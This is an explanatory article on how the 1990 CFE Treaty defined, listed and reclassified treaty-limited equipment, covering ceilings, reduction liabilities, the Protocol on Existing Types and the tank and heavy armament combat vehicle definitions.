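# Defining and Reclassifying Treaty-Limited Equipment under the CFE Treaty

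## What the CFE Treaty limited and why definitions decided the count

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped the number of battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could keep between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. According to the preamble, the treaty was meant to create a stable balance of forces at lower levels and eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. Negotiations began in Vienna in March 1989. Earlier talks on troop numbers had ended that February after about 15 years without a workable agreement, according to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), the package of documents sent to the Senate with the treaty.

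Before anyone could count weapons, the parties had to agree on what belonged in each category. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, the five categories covered more than 240 types of equipment, including 24 types of tank and over 100 types of artillery. Some were hard to place, such as a light tracked vehicle with a large gun, or a troop carrier rebuilt so that it no longer carries troops. The negotiators had to coin the term "armored combat vehicle" for the category covering armored personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles. A heavy armament combat vehicle weighs at least 6.0 tonnes and has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, but is neither a tank nor a troop carrier as the treaty defines them.

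### The parties, the area and the ceilings

The treaty divided its signatories into two groups. One was the sixteen members of NATO, and the other was Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. Both groups received the same ceilings, although the Eastern group started with far more ground equipment.

Those ceilings applied only inside the area of application, the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands such as the Azores and Svalbard. An American tank therefore counted in Germany but not in Texas. On Soviet territory, the boundary followed the Ural Mountains, the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. In Turkey, a line across the country excluded the southeast.

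When the 22 states signed the treaty, they declared 201,005 pieces of treaty-limited equipment across its five weapon categories. The table shows the ceilings beside those declarations, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces them.

| Category | Ceiling per group | Ceiling for any one state | Declared by NATO states | Declared by Warsaw Pact states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
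| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

The two groups' ceilings add up to 157,600 items, so the declared total was more than 43,000 above what the treaty would eventually allow.

The "sufficiency rule" limited each state to about one third of the total allowed to both groups together, such as 13,300 of 40,000 tanks. For aircraft and helicopters, the share was closer to 38 percent. According to the White House documents, the rule would in practice bind only the Soviet Union, since no other party had forces that large.

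The treaty also set limits within the main ones. Of a group's 30,000 armored combat vehicles, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament combat vehicles. The type of armored combat vehicle therefore mattered, even when nobody doubted that a machine was one. Each group also had to keep some of its ground equipment in fenced storage sites rather than in active units, including 3,500 of its 20,000 tanks if it used its full allowance. Limits in four geographic zones, three of them nested around Germany and one covering the northern and southern flanks, prevented either side from massing its ground weapons in one place. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they could cross a zone quickly.

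### From a ceiling to a number of weapons to destroy

The treaty's ceilings applied to each group of states as a whole, so each group divided its allowance among its members. Every state then notified the others of its "maximum levels for holdings", the most it would keep in each category. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) recounts that the Warsaw Pact states settled their shares in a treaty signed in Budapest on 3 November 1990, while NATO's members agreed theirs informally in Brussels. The Budapest treaty allotted the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks, slightly fewer than the sufficiency rule allowed. A state could later raise its level only if another member of its group lowered its own enough to keep the group within its ceilings.

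The gap between what a state had and what it could keep became its reduction liability, the number of items it had to remove by the treaty's procedures. For each category the minimum was:

reduction liability = (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater) − (maximum level for holdings)

States had 40 months from entry into force to make these reductions, with at least 25 percent complete by month 16 and 60 percent by month 28. The Federation of American Scientists dates entry into force to July 1992, which puts the end of the period in November 1995.

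The wording of a definition could change how much equipment a state had to remove. Suppose a state's army has 5,000 vehicles that might count as armored combat vehicles, both at signature and at entry into force, and its maximum level is 3,500. If all of them meet the definition, the state must remove 1,500. If the negotiators had worded the definition a little more narrowly, so that 1,000 of the vehicles fell outside it, the state would have to remove only 500.

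| | All 5,000 vehicles count | 1,000 vehicles fall outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings that count | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Maximum level | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Reduction liability | 1,500 | 500 |
| Removed by month 16, at least | 375 | 125 |
| Removed by month 28, at least | 900 | 300 |
| Vehicles left after month 40 | 3,500 | 4,500 |

The ceiling is the same in both columns, but the state in the second column destroys a third as many vehicles and ends up with 1,000 more. The NATO states' combined liability for armored combat vehicles was 4,631, so a shift of 1,000 would have been more than a fifth of it.

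A state already below its maximum level has nothing to destroy under either definition, but a narrower definition lets it buy more equipment before reaching that level. This helps explain why the two groups wanted different definitions. When the treaty was signed, NATO was below its ceiling for combat aircraft and the Eastern group was 1,572 aircraft above its own. During the talks, the Eastern states proposed excluding defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used as trainers, arguing that these had no offensive mission, while NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions.

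States had to make such arguments before the numbers became binding. Once a state had notified its reduction liability, it could not lower that figure simply by describing its vehicles differently. Under Article VIII, a state notifying a lower liability had to match the decrease with an equal increase elsewhere in its group, either in another member's holdings (within that member's maximum level) or in another member's liability. Relabeling could therefore reduce the amount of equipment one state had to destroy, but it brought no gain to the group as a whole.

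The location of equipment at signature mattered just as much. A state could not simply withdraw excess equipment that was in the area on that day, but it could move equipment out beforehand. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that the Soviet Union had sent tens of thousands of tanks, artillery pieces and armored combat vehicles to storage east of the Urals before it signed. Some of these transfers followed from unilateral cuts and withdrawal agreements with its allies, but the committee judged that others were meant to avoid the destruction requirements. US officials had earlier predicted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 items, but by November 1991 the committee put the figure at about 23,000. In a political declaration of June 1991, separate from the treaty, Moscow promised to eliminate at least 14,500 of the weapons it had withdrawn, including 6,000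 tanks.

### Limited, reported, or outside the treaty

The treaty uses two phrases that are easy to confuse. Equipment "limited by the Treaty" is the treaty-limited equipment described above, the weapons that count against the ceilings. Equipment "subject to the Treaty" also includes other machines that states had to report and that inspectors might look at. An item could therefore be limited, subject to the Treaty but not limited, or in neither category.

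- **Limited.** The item counts against the ceilings and is also reported. A battle tank in an army unit in Poland is an example.
- **Reported but not limited.** States declare the item, but can have as many as they like. This status covers trainer aircraft without weapons, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters and look-alikes. A look-alike shares its chassis and outward appearance with a troop carrier, but cannot carry an infantry squad and has no gun of 20 mm or more.
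- **Outside the treaty.** States need not report the item at all. An armored ambulance on a personnel carrier's chassis belongs here, because the negotiators deferred to the protection that the Geneva Convention of 1949 gives to ambulances.

Armored bridge-laying vehicles were not treaty-limited equipment, but each group could still have no more than 740 of them in active units and had to keep the rest in storage. A weapon that met a definition could be exempt from the ceilings because of who held it or why, for instance if it belonged to a historical collection or was still being manufactured.

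The middle status gave the system much of its flexibility and much of its risk. The Federation of American Scientists counts 21 types of look-alike on the chassis of a single American personnel carrier, the M-113. Armies use such vehicles, and nobody proposed to scrap them all. But each resembles a limited weapon closely enough that an inspector who sees one from a distance may not know which it is. Because look-alikes were reported, the other parties knew where they were and how many there should be.

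For weapons that did count, the treaty prescribed how a state could take them off the books. Destruction was available in every category. In the case of a tank, a state could cut it up, blow it up, deform it or smash it with a steel wrecking ball. The alternatives varied:

| Category | Ways of meeting a reduction liability other than destruction |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Conversion to non-military use, static display, use as ground targets |
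| Armored combat vehicles | Conversion to non-military use, static display, use as ground targets, modification of one type of armored personnel carrier |
| Artillery | Static display; for self-propelled pieces, use as ground targets |
| Combat aircraft | Static display, ground instruction, use as target drones, reclassification of certain trainers |
| Specialized attack helicopters | Static display, ground instruction |
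| Multi-purpose attack helicopters | Static display, ground instruction, recategorization |

Several of these had quotas. For example, a state could convert tanks into bulldozers, cranes or fire engines only up to 5.7 percent of its maximum level or 150 tanks, whichever was greater.

The CFE Treaty let states remove some aircraft and helicopters from the count while keeping them in military service. A state could reclassify a listed combat-capable trainer aircraft by certifying that it was unarmed, after disarming it where necessary. A state could also recategorize a multi-purpose attack helicopter, one designed for several military functions as well as for firing guided weapons, by certifying that it could not use such weapons. A specialized attack helicopter, designed primarily to fire guided weapons, could not be removed from the count this way. Other states could send inspectors to monitor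 the certification because an aircraft that still flies, unlike a wrecked tank, is not itself proof of its removal from the count.

To allow for the ordinary retirement of old equipment, the treaty also let a state exclude decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal from its count. The state could exclude no more than one percent of its notified holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater, and had to keep them at no more than eight sites declared to the other states. Without a cap, a state could have kept any number of usable tanks out of the count by labeling them as scrap.

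### Doubtful cases and the treaty's later fate

Each state compiled its own declarations, and receiving a declaration did not mean endorsing it. The parties took disputes over declarations or the interpretation of definitions to the Joint Consultative Group, a body in Vienna on which every party sat. Any state could put any issue about the treaty on the agenda. The group dealt with suspected circumvention, differences of interpretation and technical questions, and it updated the treaty's Protocol on Existing Types, which lists weapon types by name.

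The group decided by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so one state could block a change to the lists. An agreed update did not count as an amendment, so no parliament had to ratify it, and the lists could follow new models as armies acquired them. The group could also refine how the definitions were applied, but rewriting them, or making any other change beyond minor administrative or technical improvements, needed the approval of all the parties through the full amendment procedure.

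Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 (TRT World, *Belarus suspends participation in European military treaty*) and withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO's members announced the same day that they would suspend their own obligations, with effect from 7 December according to the Arms Control Association. In September 2026 Ukraine's president suspended a 1996 agreement on the flank zones by decree, and on 28 September he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty itself. The Ukrainian commentator Вишневський (2026), in *Не минуло й трьох років*, describes Ukraine as the last country in Europe for which the treaty had remained in operation.

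## The list of named weapon types

The CFE Treaty classifies weapons in two ways. Article II defines each category in words, with thresholds such as a tank's minimum weight and gun caliber. The Protocol on Existing Types names the weapons that the parties' forces held in 1990 and assigns each to a category. Both texts appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). In 1991 the White House sent the Senate an article-by-article analysis of them, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. The analysis is detailed, but it gives the American reading. It notes, for instance, that the Soviet Union disagreed with that reading on the scope of the counting rule in Article III.

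### Why the treaty has both

If the treaty had used only definitions, each state would have decided which of its weapons met them, and other states could have disputed those decisions after signature. They might have argued over what a vehicle weighed without its fuel, ammunition and crew, or whether it was designed mainly to carry troops. A list of names avoids those arguments, but it covers only the weapons its drafters know about. With only a list, a new tank that entered service in 1995 would not have counted until all the parties agreed to add it.

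The negotiators therefore used the definitions to draw up the list. According to the White House analysis, they set the weight and gun thresholds for tanks specifically to decide which armored vehicles of the day belonged on the tank list, and every tank on the 1990 list meets them.

Sometimes the negotiators instead worded a definition to fit what they had agreed about a particular weapon. The definition of a tank has a sentence about future wheeled vehicles because the parties had agreed that the Centauro, an Italian wheeled vehicle then under development, would count as a tank once it entered service. The artillery definition reflects a compromise that kept a Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun off the list.

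The list determines the classification of equipment that existed in 1990. The tank list, for example, is followed by a rule that all models and versions of the listed types "shall be deemed" to be battle tanks. Their classification therefore does not depend on any later measurement. A listed tank would still count as a tank even if a state stripped off enough armor to bring it below the 16.5-tonne threshold.

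Whether newer equipment counts depends on the treaty's definitions. The counting rules in Article III apply to tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters "as defined in Article II" and do not mention the list. A new tank in the area of application therefore counts even if it is not yet on the list, unless one of the treaty's exemptions applies.

### The layout of the lists

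Section I of the Protocol contains ten lists of weapons that count against the ceilings: one for tanks, three for armored combat vehicles, three for artillery, one for combat aircraft and two for attack helicopters. Section II contains six lists of equipment that states report but that does not count against those ceilings: primary trainer aircraft, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters, armored bridge-layers and the two kinds of look-alike. Bridge-layers in active units are still subject to a separate cap.

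Most of the lists have two columns with no headings. The parties never formally agreed on what the columns mean, but according to the American analysis, the left one generally shows the equipment of NATO's members and the right one shows that of the Eastern group. Some Soviet designs appear in both because Germany took over the East German army's equipment at unification in October 1990. The tank list has 24 entries but names 21 different tanks, because the T-54, T-55 and T-72 each appear twice.

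### The type rule and the modified rule

An entry usually names a basic type, and the type rule extends it to every model and version of that type. The entry "M-60", for example, covers the American M-60A1, M-60A1 Rise/Passive and M-60A3. The American analysis describes these as slightly modified but externally similar versions of one tank. The same rule applies to heavy armament combat vehicles, artillery and combat aircraft.

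This kept the lists short, and it means a state cannot remove a tank from the count by upgrading it and giving it a new designation. Inspectors who recognize an M-60 can count it without working out which version it is.

The Protocol specifies the version of a vehicle when the version matters. It lists the Dutch YPR-765 as an armored personnel carrier but the "YPR-765 (25mm)" as an infantry fighting vehicle, because a 25 mm gun meets the 20 mm threshold for a fighting vehicle. Read literally, the rule for personnel carriers would also cover the 25 mm version, but presumably the more specific entry prevails.

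Personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles needed a modified rule because armies had built so many other vehicles on the same chassis. All models and versions of a listed type count unless the Protocol names them as look-alikes. The American analysis gives the example of the BTR-40, a Soviet personnel carrier whose only listed look-alike is a command version, the BTR-40 CP.

| Vehicle | Where it appears in the Protocol | Result |
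|---|---|---|
| M-60A3 | Not by name, but "M-60" is on the tank list | Counts as a tank |
| BTR-40 | On the personnel carrier list | Counts as an armored combat vehicle |
| BTR-40 CP | On the look-alike list | States report it, but it does not count |
| Any other BTR-40 variant | Not by name, but "BTR-40" is on the personnel carrier list | Counts as an armored combat vehicle |

As the last row shows, an unlisted BTR-40 variant counts on the American reading even if it appears to be a look-alike or cannot do the job of an ordinary BTR-40. For example, if an army turned some of its BTR-40s into workshops with no room for an infantry squad, they would fit the treaty's definition of a look-alike, but the army would have to keep counting them until the parties added the workshop version to the look-alike list.

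That puts the burden on the state that wants the exception, which matters because any one state can block a change. If variants had counted only once the parties listed them, the owner could have kept a new one out of the count by objecting. Under the modified rule, the variant already counts, so the owner's objection doesn't exclude it.

A footnote makes a further exception by letting states convert the MT-LB, a multipurpose armored carrier, into a look-alike. The helicopter rules also make exceptions for some versions of the Soviet Mi-24 and for types on both an attack list and a support list.

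A weakness of the type rule is that Article II does not define "type", "model" or "version". If a state extensively rebuilds an old vehicle, other states may consider it a version of the old type, which counts automatically, while the owner may call it a new type, which counts only if it meets a definition. Section II lists the M60 AVLB, a bridge-layer on the M-60 chassis, as equipment not subject to an ordinary ceiling, yet the type rule for tanks has no exception for it. The parties evidently did not regard a bridge-layer as a version of the tank, but they left no general test for telling the two apart.

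### Photographs and technical data

The Protocol required every state to give the others photographs and technical data for each of its listed types when it signed the treaty, so that inspectors could recognize each type. According to the American analysis, the states exchanged this material in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing in Paris.

For each type, one model or version serves as the "exemplar", which the state photographs from one side, from the front and from above. The state does not have to photograph other versions unless they have significant differences visible from outside, but it must write their names on the exemplar's photographs. One set of M-60 photographs can represent several versions of the tank. Because a look-alike may be hard to tell from a troop carrier from outside, the state must also photograph the interior feature that makes it a look-alike.

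An annex to the Protocol sets standards for the photographs:

- They are black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimeters, in sharp focus and with the object contrasting with the background.
- Except in the view from above, the camera is level with the equipment and points along its long axis or at right angles to it.
- The object fills at least 80 percent of the picture's height or width.
- A measuring rod with alternating black and white half-meter sections stands on, against or close to the object.
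- A label gives the names the photograph represents and the date when the state took it.

Anyone can use the rod in the picture to estimate the object's dimensions. The fixed angles make it easier to compare one photograph with another, or with a vehicle at an inspection site.

The technical data go on the side view. Besides the name of the type and the name its owner uses, the annex asks for very little:

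| Category | Further data |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles | Main gun caliber and unladen weight |
| Personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and their look-alikes | Type and caliber of armament |
| Artillery | Caliber |
| Primary trainer aircraft | Type of armament, if any |
| Combat aircraft, helicopters and bridge-layers | None |

For ground weapons, these are largely the figures the definitions use. Unladen weight appears only for tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles, the two categories with a weight threshold. Combat aircraft and attack helicopters have no numerical threshold in Article II, so a state supplies only their names and pictures.

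The Protocol limits the parties' agreement to the types on the lists and the categories of data, so a state that agreed to the list did not thereby accept the figures that other states supplied. Each state is responsible only for the accuracy of its own data. If a state declares a weight of 16.2 tonnes for a new tracked vehicle with a 75 mm gun, just under the threshold for a tank, the others can receive that figure and still maintain that the vehicle weighs more.

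### Adding a new weapon

The lists were valid as of the day of signature, so the Protocol includes a procedure for updating them:

1. A new type, or a new model or version of a listed type, enters service with a state's armed forces in the area of application. The state notifies all the other parties.
2. At the same time, it sends them the photographs and technical data.
3. The parties begin action to update the lists as soon as possible, and no later than 60 days after the notification.
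4. The Joint Consultative Group decides on the change by consensus.
5. The update takes effect without ratification.

States must give notice of new types that meet a definition in Article II or fall under one of the Protocol's categories. According to the American analysis, the second condition is necessary because Article II does not define primary trainer aircraft or unarmed transport helicopters. Without it, a state could have introduced a new trainer without giving notice.

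The treaty requires the parties only to "initiate update actions" within the 60-day limit and sets no date for a decision. An update can therefore start on time and remain unfinished for as long as one state objects. The White House analysis, in its commentary on Article II, nevertheless describes the limit as the deadline for updating the list.

Only an explicit objection breaks consensus, according to the American analysis of the group's powers, so a state with no interest in a new howitzer can let the change through by staying silent. The parties declared one list final and closed to updates: the list of trainer aircraft that states could disarm and remove from the count.

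Notification depends on where a weapon is and who has it. If the US Army introduces a new tank only in North America, the United States need not report it. A state also need not report a weapon that crosses the area of application in seven days or less, or one it uses exclusively for research and development. Other states may therefore know about a weapon for years, from the press or their own intelligence, before the Protocol requires its owner to send them a photograph.

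The parties applied the rules on photographs, notifications and updates provisionally from signature so that the lists would not fall behind while parliaments considered the treaty. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition dates entry into force to 9 November 1992. Until then, the Joint Consultative Group had only limited powers. Its general task of updating the lists did not apply provisionally, but under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group* it could consider issues about any provision that did. This appears to have given states a way to discuss new weapons before the treaty was fully in force.

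### Unreported weapons and the French VBC-90

The update procedure begins with a notification from the owner, and the White House analysis considers what other states can do if the owner fails to send one. If a state sees what appears to be an unreported new type, or a new version of a listed one, in another state's territory, it can raise the matter directly with the owner or in the Joint Consultative Group. The owner then has to explain why it did not report the weapon. If the explanation satisfies the concerned states, for example by showing that the vehicle is not new, the matter ends there. If it does not, or if the owner admits that it should have reported the weapon, the other states may take any action that the treaty and international law allow.

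The analysis derives the owner's duty to explain from Article XVI, which obliges the parties to address compliance questions within the group but does not expressly require an individual state to explain an omission. The procedure also does not end with a ruling. The owner sits in the group and can object to any decision against it, so the other states may have to choose between dropping the matter and responding outside the group.

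An unlisted weapon still counts toward the limits if it meets the definitions in the treaty, under Article III. A state that fails to report a type of tank has therefore broken its duty to notify, and may also have exceeded its maximum level. This is harder to prove than with a listed type, which the other states need only recognize. They have to show that the unlisted vehicle meets the definition, and must do so without the photographs and data that its owner should have sent.

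A weapon can also be missing from the list for a legitimate reason. The VBC-90 is a French armored vehicle that meets the definition of a heavy armament combat vehicle, but in 1990 only France's paramilitary forces had it. Under the treaty, equipment is "in service" with conventional armed forces unless an internal security organization holds it or another exemption applies. Since the VBC-90 was not in service, the negotiators did not list it. France still had to report it in information exchanges, but the exemption for internal security forces kept it out of the count.

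An inspector therefore cannot conclude from a missing name that the treaty does not apply. Tanks count even when a paramilitary force holds them, because the internal security exemption does not cover tanks. The Protocol requires states to notify new types only when they enter service with the armed forces, so a wholly new tank given only to a paramilitary force could be missing from the list. It would still count against the ceiling because it would meet the treaty's definition of a tank.

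### How well the lists could keep up

In 1990 the list made classification much more certain. Nobody had to weigh a tank or measure a gun to categorize a familiar type, and each state could use names and numbers to calculate how much it had to destroy. However, some harmless variants counted because no one had listed them as exceptions, and the list began to go out of date immediately.

The effect of an outdated list depends on what is missing from it. A missing tank variant makes little difference, because the type rule already covers it. If a look-alike is missing, its owner must count a vehicle that cannot carry troops, and so has a strong reason to report it. The main risk is a new type of combat vehicle near one of the thresholds. Its owner may gain from delay, and the other states must argue about its weight and purpose, as they would without a list.

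The Joint Consultative Group changed technical lists by decision. On 12 October 1993, it added the PT-76, which the Protocol classifies as a heavy armament combat vehicle, to the vehicles that states could convert to non-military use, and set an additional procedure for the conversion (Joint Consultative Group, 1993). The decision concerned how to dispose of a weapon already on the existing-types list, so it is only indirect evidence of how the group would handle a new and contested weapon.

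When the parties revised the treaty in 1999, nine years after signing it, they kept the combination of definitions and lists, which they evidently still found workable. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which 30 states negotiated, never entered into force. It would have replaced the two groups' ceilings with national ones, but it kept the Protocol on Existing Types as an integral part of the treaty and amended Article II without changing the definitions of the five weapon categories.

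The lists withstood technical change better than political breakdown. After Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007, its delegates kept attending the Joint Consultative Group. According to *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in Moscow* (Felgenhauer, 2015), they did so as a gesture of good will and in the hope that the group might become a forum for negotiating a new agreement. For more than seven years, Russia therefore regarded its own obligations as suspended but kept its seat in a body where a single objection could stop an update. The Dutch government's treaty database records that in November 2011 Belgium, Bulgaria and other states announced in the group that they would stop carrying out certain obligations toward Russia (Verdragenbank, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

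RFE/RL's *Russia suspends participation in conventional arms consulting group* (2015) reported that Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group on 11 March 2015. Its absence removed one possible objection to updating the lists, but the other parties still had no Russian notifications to work from. Even if they identified a new Russian tank by their own means and applied the definition to it, they could not make Russia supply the photographs, caliber and weight.

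## Battle tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles

When an armored vehicle is not on the lists, states have to use the definitions in Article II. The definition of a battle tank has three parts: a description of what a tank does, a set of measurements, and a sentence about wheeled vehicles.

### The tank definition

The functional description covers a self-propelled armored fighting vehicle that has:

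- heavy firepower, mainly from a direct-fire gun with a high muzzle velocity
- high mobility across country
- a high level of protection
- some main purpose other than carrying combat troops

In direct fire, the gunner aims straight at a visible target, and a high muzzle velocity helps the shell pierce armor. In the description, such vehicles are also the principal weapon of tank and other armored formations. The description contains no numbers, so two states could disagree about whether a light tank's protection is "high".

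The CFE Treaty's numerical criteria for a battle tank are less open to dispute than its descriptive ones. A battle tank is a tracked vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through 360 degrees.

The requirement for a fully rotating gun keeps some very heavy vehicles out of the battle tank category. The Soviet SU-100 and ISU-152 and the German JPK-90 have large guns set into the front of the hull, so the crew has to turn the whole vehicle to aim far to either side. The ISU-152 weighs more than 40 tonnes, about as much as a T-72 tank, yet the Protocol on Existing Types lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

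Under the wheeled clause, a wheeled armored fighting vehicle "entering into service" is also a battle tank if it meets all the other criteria for tracked tanks, including those for gun, unladen weight and battlefield role.

### Function before measurements

According to the White House analysis, the functional description takes precedence over the rest of the definition. The analysis bases this on the treaty's layout, which indents the paragraph of measurements beneath the description. *Preamble*, the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty articles, runs the two paragraphs together, so its readers would miss the indentation. The analysis applies the same order of precedence to armored combat vehicles. This order holds only within a definition, and no definition in Article II takes precedence over another.

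A vehicle can meet all of the treaty's measurements for a battle tank and still not count as one, because the definition also describes the vehicle's function. The American M-109 self-propelled howitzer has tracks, weighs well over 16.5 tonnes and carries a 155 mm gun in a fully rotating turret, but it is listed as artillery because its main job is to fire over long distances at targets the crew cannot see.

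The American reading becomes more contentious when a vehicle serves as a tank but fails one of the measurements. The White House analysis cites a future vehicle with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more capable than existing ones. For example, a 40-tonne tracked vehicle whose 60 mm gun pierced armor as well as a present-day 105 mm gun would fail the caliber test for a tank. It would not be a heavy armament combat vehicle either, because that category has the same 75 mm minimum. If it carried no infantry, it would not be a troop carrier, so on a strict reading of the measurements it would fit none of the treaty's specific categories.

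The American reading is only that such a vehicle "might very well be deemed a battle tank", not that it would count automatically. The Joint Consultative Group or a conference of the parties could consider the case and change the measurements if everyone agreed, but the state that built the vehicle could object. Lowering the minimum caliber for every tank in Europe would also be hard to present as a minor technical change, so it would probably need the full amendment procedure.

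The owner can also argue from the treaty's wording. Article II states that battle tanks "are" tracked vehicles of a certain weight with a certain gun, which reads like a requirement. *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser 1990), a report for the US Department of Energy written during the talks, reproduces a looser NATO draft from February 1990, in which the tanks "currently" in the parties' forces "include" vehicles with the listed measurements. The White House analysis still treats the measurements as criteria for current tanks, but the final treaty omits the word "currently". Although the American reading fits the purpose of a treaty meant to last indefinitely, a state defending its 60 mm gun would have a respectable case based on the text.

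Even if function takes precedence, the description refers to a gun, so a heavily armored vehicle that relied on missiles to destroy tanks could do much the same job and still fall outside it.

### Unladen weight

A vehicle ready for combat can weigh several tonnes more than the same vehicle when empty. The treaty therefore uses unladen weight, which excludes six groups of items that crews load, use up or remove. The example below is a hypothetical tracked vehicle that weighs 19.75 tonnes fully loaded and has a 90 mm gun in a turret.

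| Excluded items | Weight in this example (tonnes) | Result if the treaty counted these items (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | 0.80 | 17.25 |
| Fuel, oil and lubricants | 0.70 | 17.15 |
| Removable reactive armor | 1.00 | 17.45 |
| Spare parts, tools and accessories | 0.30 | 16.75 |
| Removable snorkeling equipment | 0.10 | 16.55 |
| Crew and their personal kit | 0.40 | 16.85 |

Together, the six exclusions subtract 3.3 tonnes, leaving the vehicle with an unladen weight of 16.45 tonnes, just below the threshold for a battle tank. If the negotiators had omitted any of the six, even the exclusion for the snorkel used to cross deep rivers, the vehicle would have been over the threshold.

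The weight of ammunition, fuel and crew varies from day to day. If it counted toward the vehicle's weight, a vehicle near the weight threshold could qualify as a tank only when its fuel tanks were full. Tools, spares and snorkels depend on the task, and crews can leave them behind before a weighing. Reactive armor consists of explosive blocks that detonate when a shell or missile hits them and disrupt its effect. An army may store the blocks in peacetime and fit them for combat.

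All six exclusions lower a vehicle's unladen weight, which helps the owner if the vehicle is near the threshold. They also give designers a reason to put protection into removable blocks instead of the hull. The only armor the treaty excludes is removable *reactive* armor, so ordinary steel plates that a crew can unbolt seem to count toward the weight, unless the owner could claim them as "accessories".

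The M-24, an American light tank from the Second World War, weighs about 18 tonnes ready for combat. It has tracks and a 75 mm gun in a rotating turret, so it meets the other criteria for a tank, but the Protocol lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle. If the negotiators applied the definitions consistently, its unladen weight must be below the 16.5-tonne minimum for tanks. Norway's NM-116, a rebuilt M-24 with a 90 mm gun, is on the tank list, so its unladen weight should be at least 16.5 tonnes. A small difference in weight apparently put two versions of much the same vehicle in different categories.

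Weight is also the hardest measurement for an outsider to check. An inspector can see the tracks, watch the turret turn and judge the caliber of the gun. FAS's *Inspections and Verification*, an excerpt from the Senate committee's report on the treaty, lists night-vision goggles, dictaphones and cameras among the equipment inspection teams could use, but these cannot be used to determine whether a vehicle weighs 16.4 or 16.6 tonnes.

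### Heavy armament combat vehicles

A heavy armament combat vehicle is an armored vehicle with cross-country capability, a built-in direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, and an unladen weight of at least 6.0 tonnes. The category excludes tanks and troop carriers, so a troop-carrying vehicle with a large gun, such as the Soviet BMP-3, counts as an infantry fighting vehicle. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee described the armored combat vehicle category as including a small number of light tanks that did not meet the tank definition. The heavy armament list contains such light tanks, along with wheeled armored cars and older vehicles whose guns cannot rotate a full 360 degrees. It names 14 types, ten of which appear only in the column that generally shows Western equipment.

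A group with the maximum of 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles could have up to 16,500 infantry fighting vehicles, since the two together could not exceed 18,000. The other 12,000 of the 30,000 armored combat vehicles it was allowed would have to be personnel carriers.

Because the sub-ceiling allowed each group only 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles, a state gained little by designing a tank slightly under the weight threshold. A tracked vehicle with a 105 mm gun and an unladen weight of 16.4 tonnes would fall outside the tank ceiling but count toward the sub-ceiling. A group with 20,000 tanks could therefore add at most 7.5 percent to that number this way.

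The six-tonne minimum excludes some gun-armed vehicles. France's Panhard AML-90 is an armored car with a 90 mm gun, but it weighs about 5.5 tonnes ready for combat and appears on none of the 1990 lists.

According to the White House analysis, the general definition of an armored combat vehicle takes precedence over the definitions of its three subcategories. This rule causes difficulty because the general definition requires only self-propulsion, armor and cross-country capability. If a vehicle could qualify without fitting any subcategory, the AML-90 would count, and an armored recovery vehicle might too. The parties evidently did not apply the rule that broadly, since the 1990 lists place every armored combat vehicle in one of the three subcategories.

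### Testing real vehicles

The lists do not give the unladen weights that states declared to each other, so the weights below are approximate combat weights from general knowledge of the vehicles. Combat weights include fuel, ammunition and crew, so the unladen weights are lower. The list entries come from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition of the treaty.

| Vehicle | Wheels or tracks | Approximate combat weight | Main gun | 1990 list | What decides the case |
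|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 (Soviet Union) | Tracks | 41 tonnes or more | 125 mm, turret | Battle tanks | Meets every test |
| PT-76 (Soviet Union) | Tracks | 14 tonnes | 76 mm, turret | Heavy armament combat vehicles | Too light for a tank |
| Scorpion (United Kingdom) | Tracks | 8 tonnes | 76 mm, turret | Heavy armament combat vehicles | Too light for a tank, but above 6.0 tonnes unladen |
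| SU-100 (Soviet Union) | Tracks | 32 tonnes | 100 mm, in the hull | Heavy armament combat vehicles | Gun cannot turn through 360 degrees |
| AMX-10RC (France) | Wheels | 16 tonnes | 105 mm, turret | Heavy armament combat vehicles | Already in service, and too light for a tank |
| Centauro (Italy) | Wheels | 25 tonnes | 105 mm, turret | None | Counts as a tank on entering service |

The PT-76 is an amphibious light tank, but the treaty classifies it as an armored combat vehicle because even its loaded weight is below 16.5 tonnes. The Scorpion is much lighter but counts the same toward the 1,500 sub-ceiling.

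### The AMX-10RC and the Centauro

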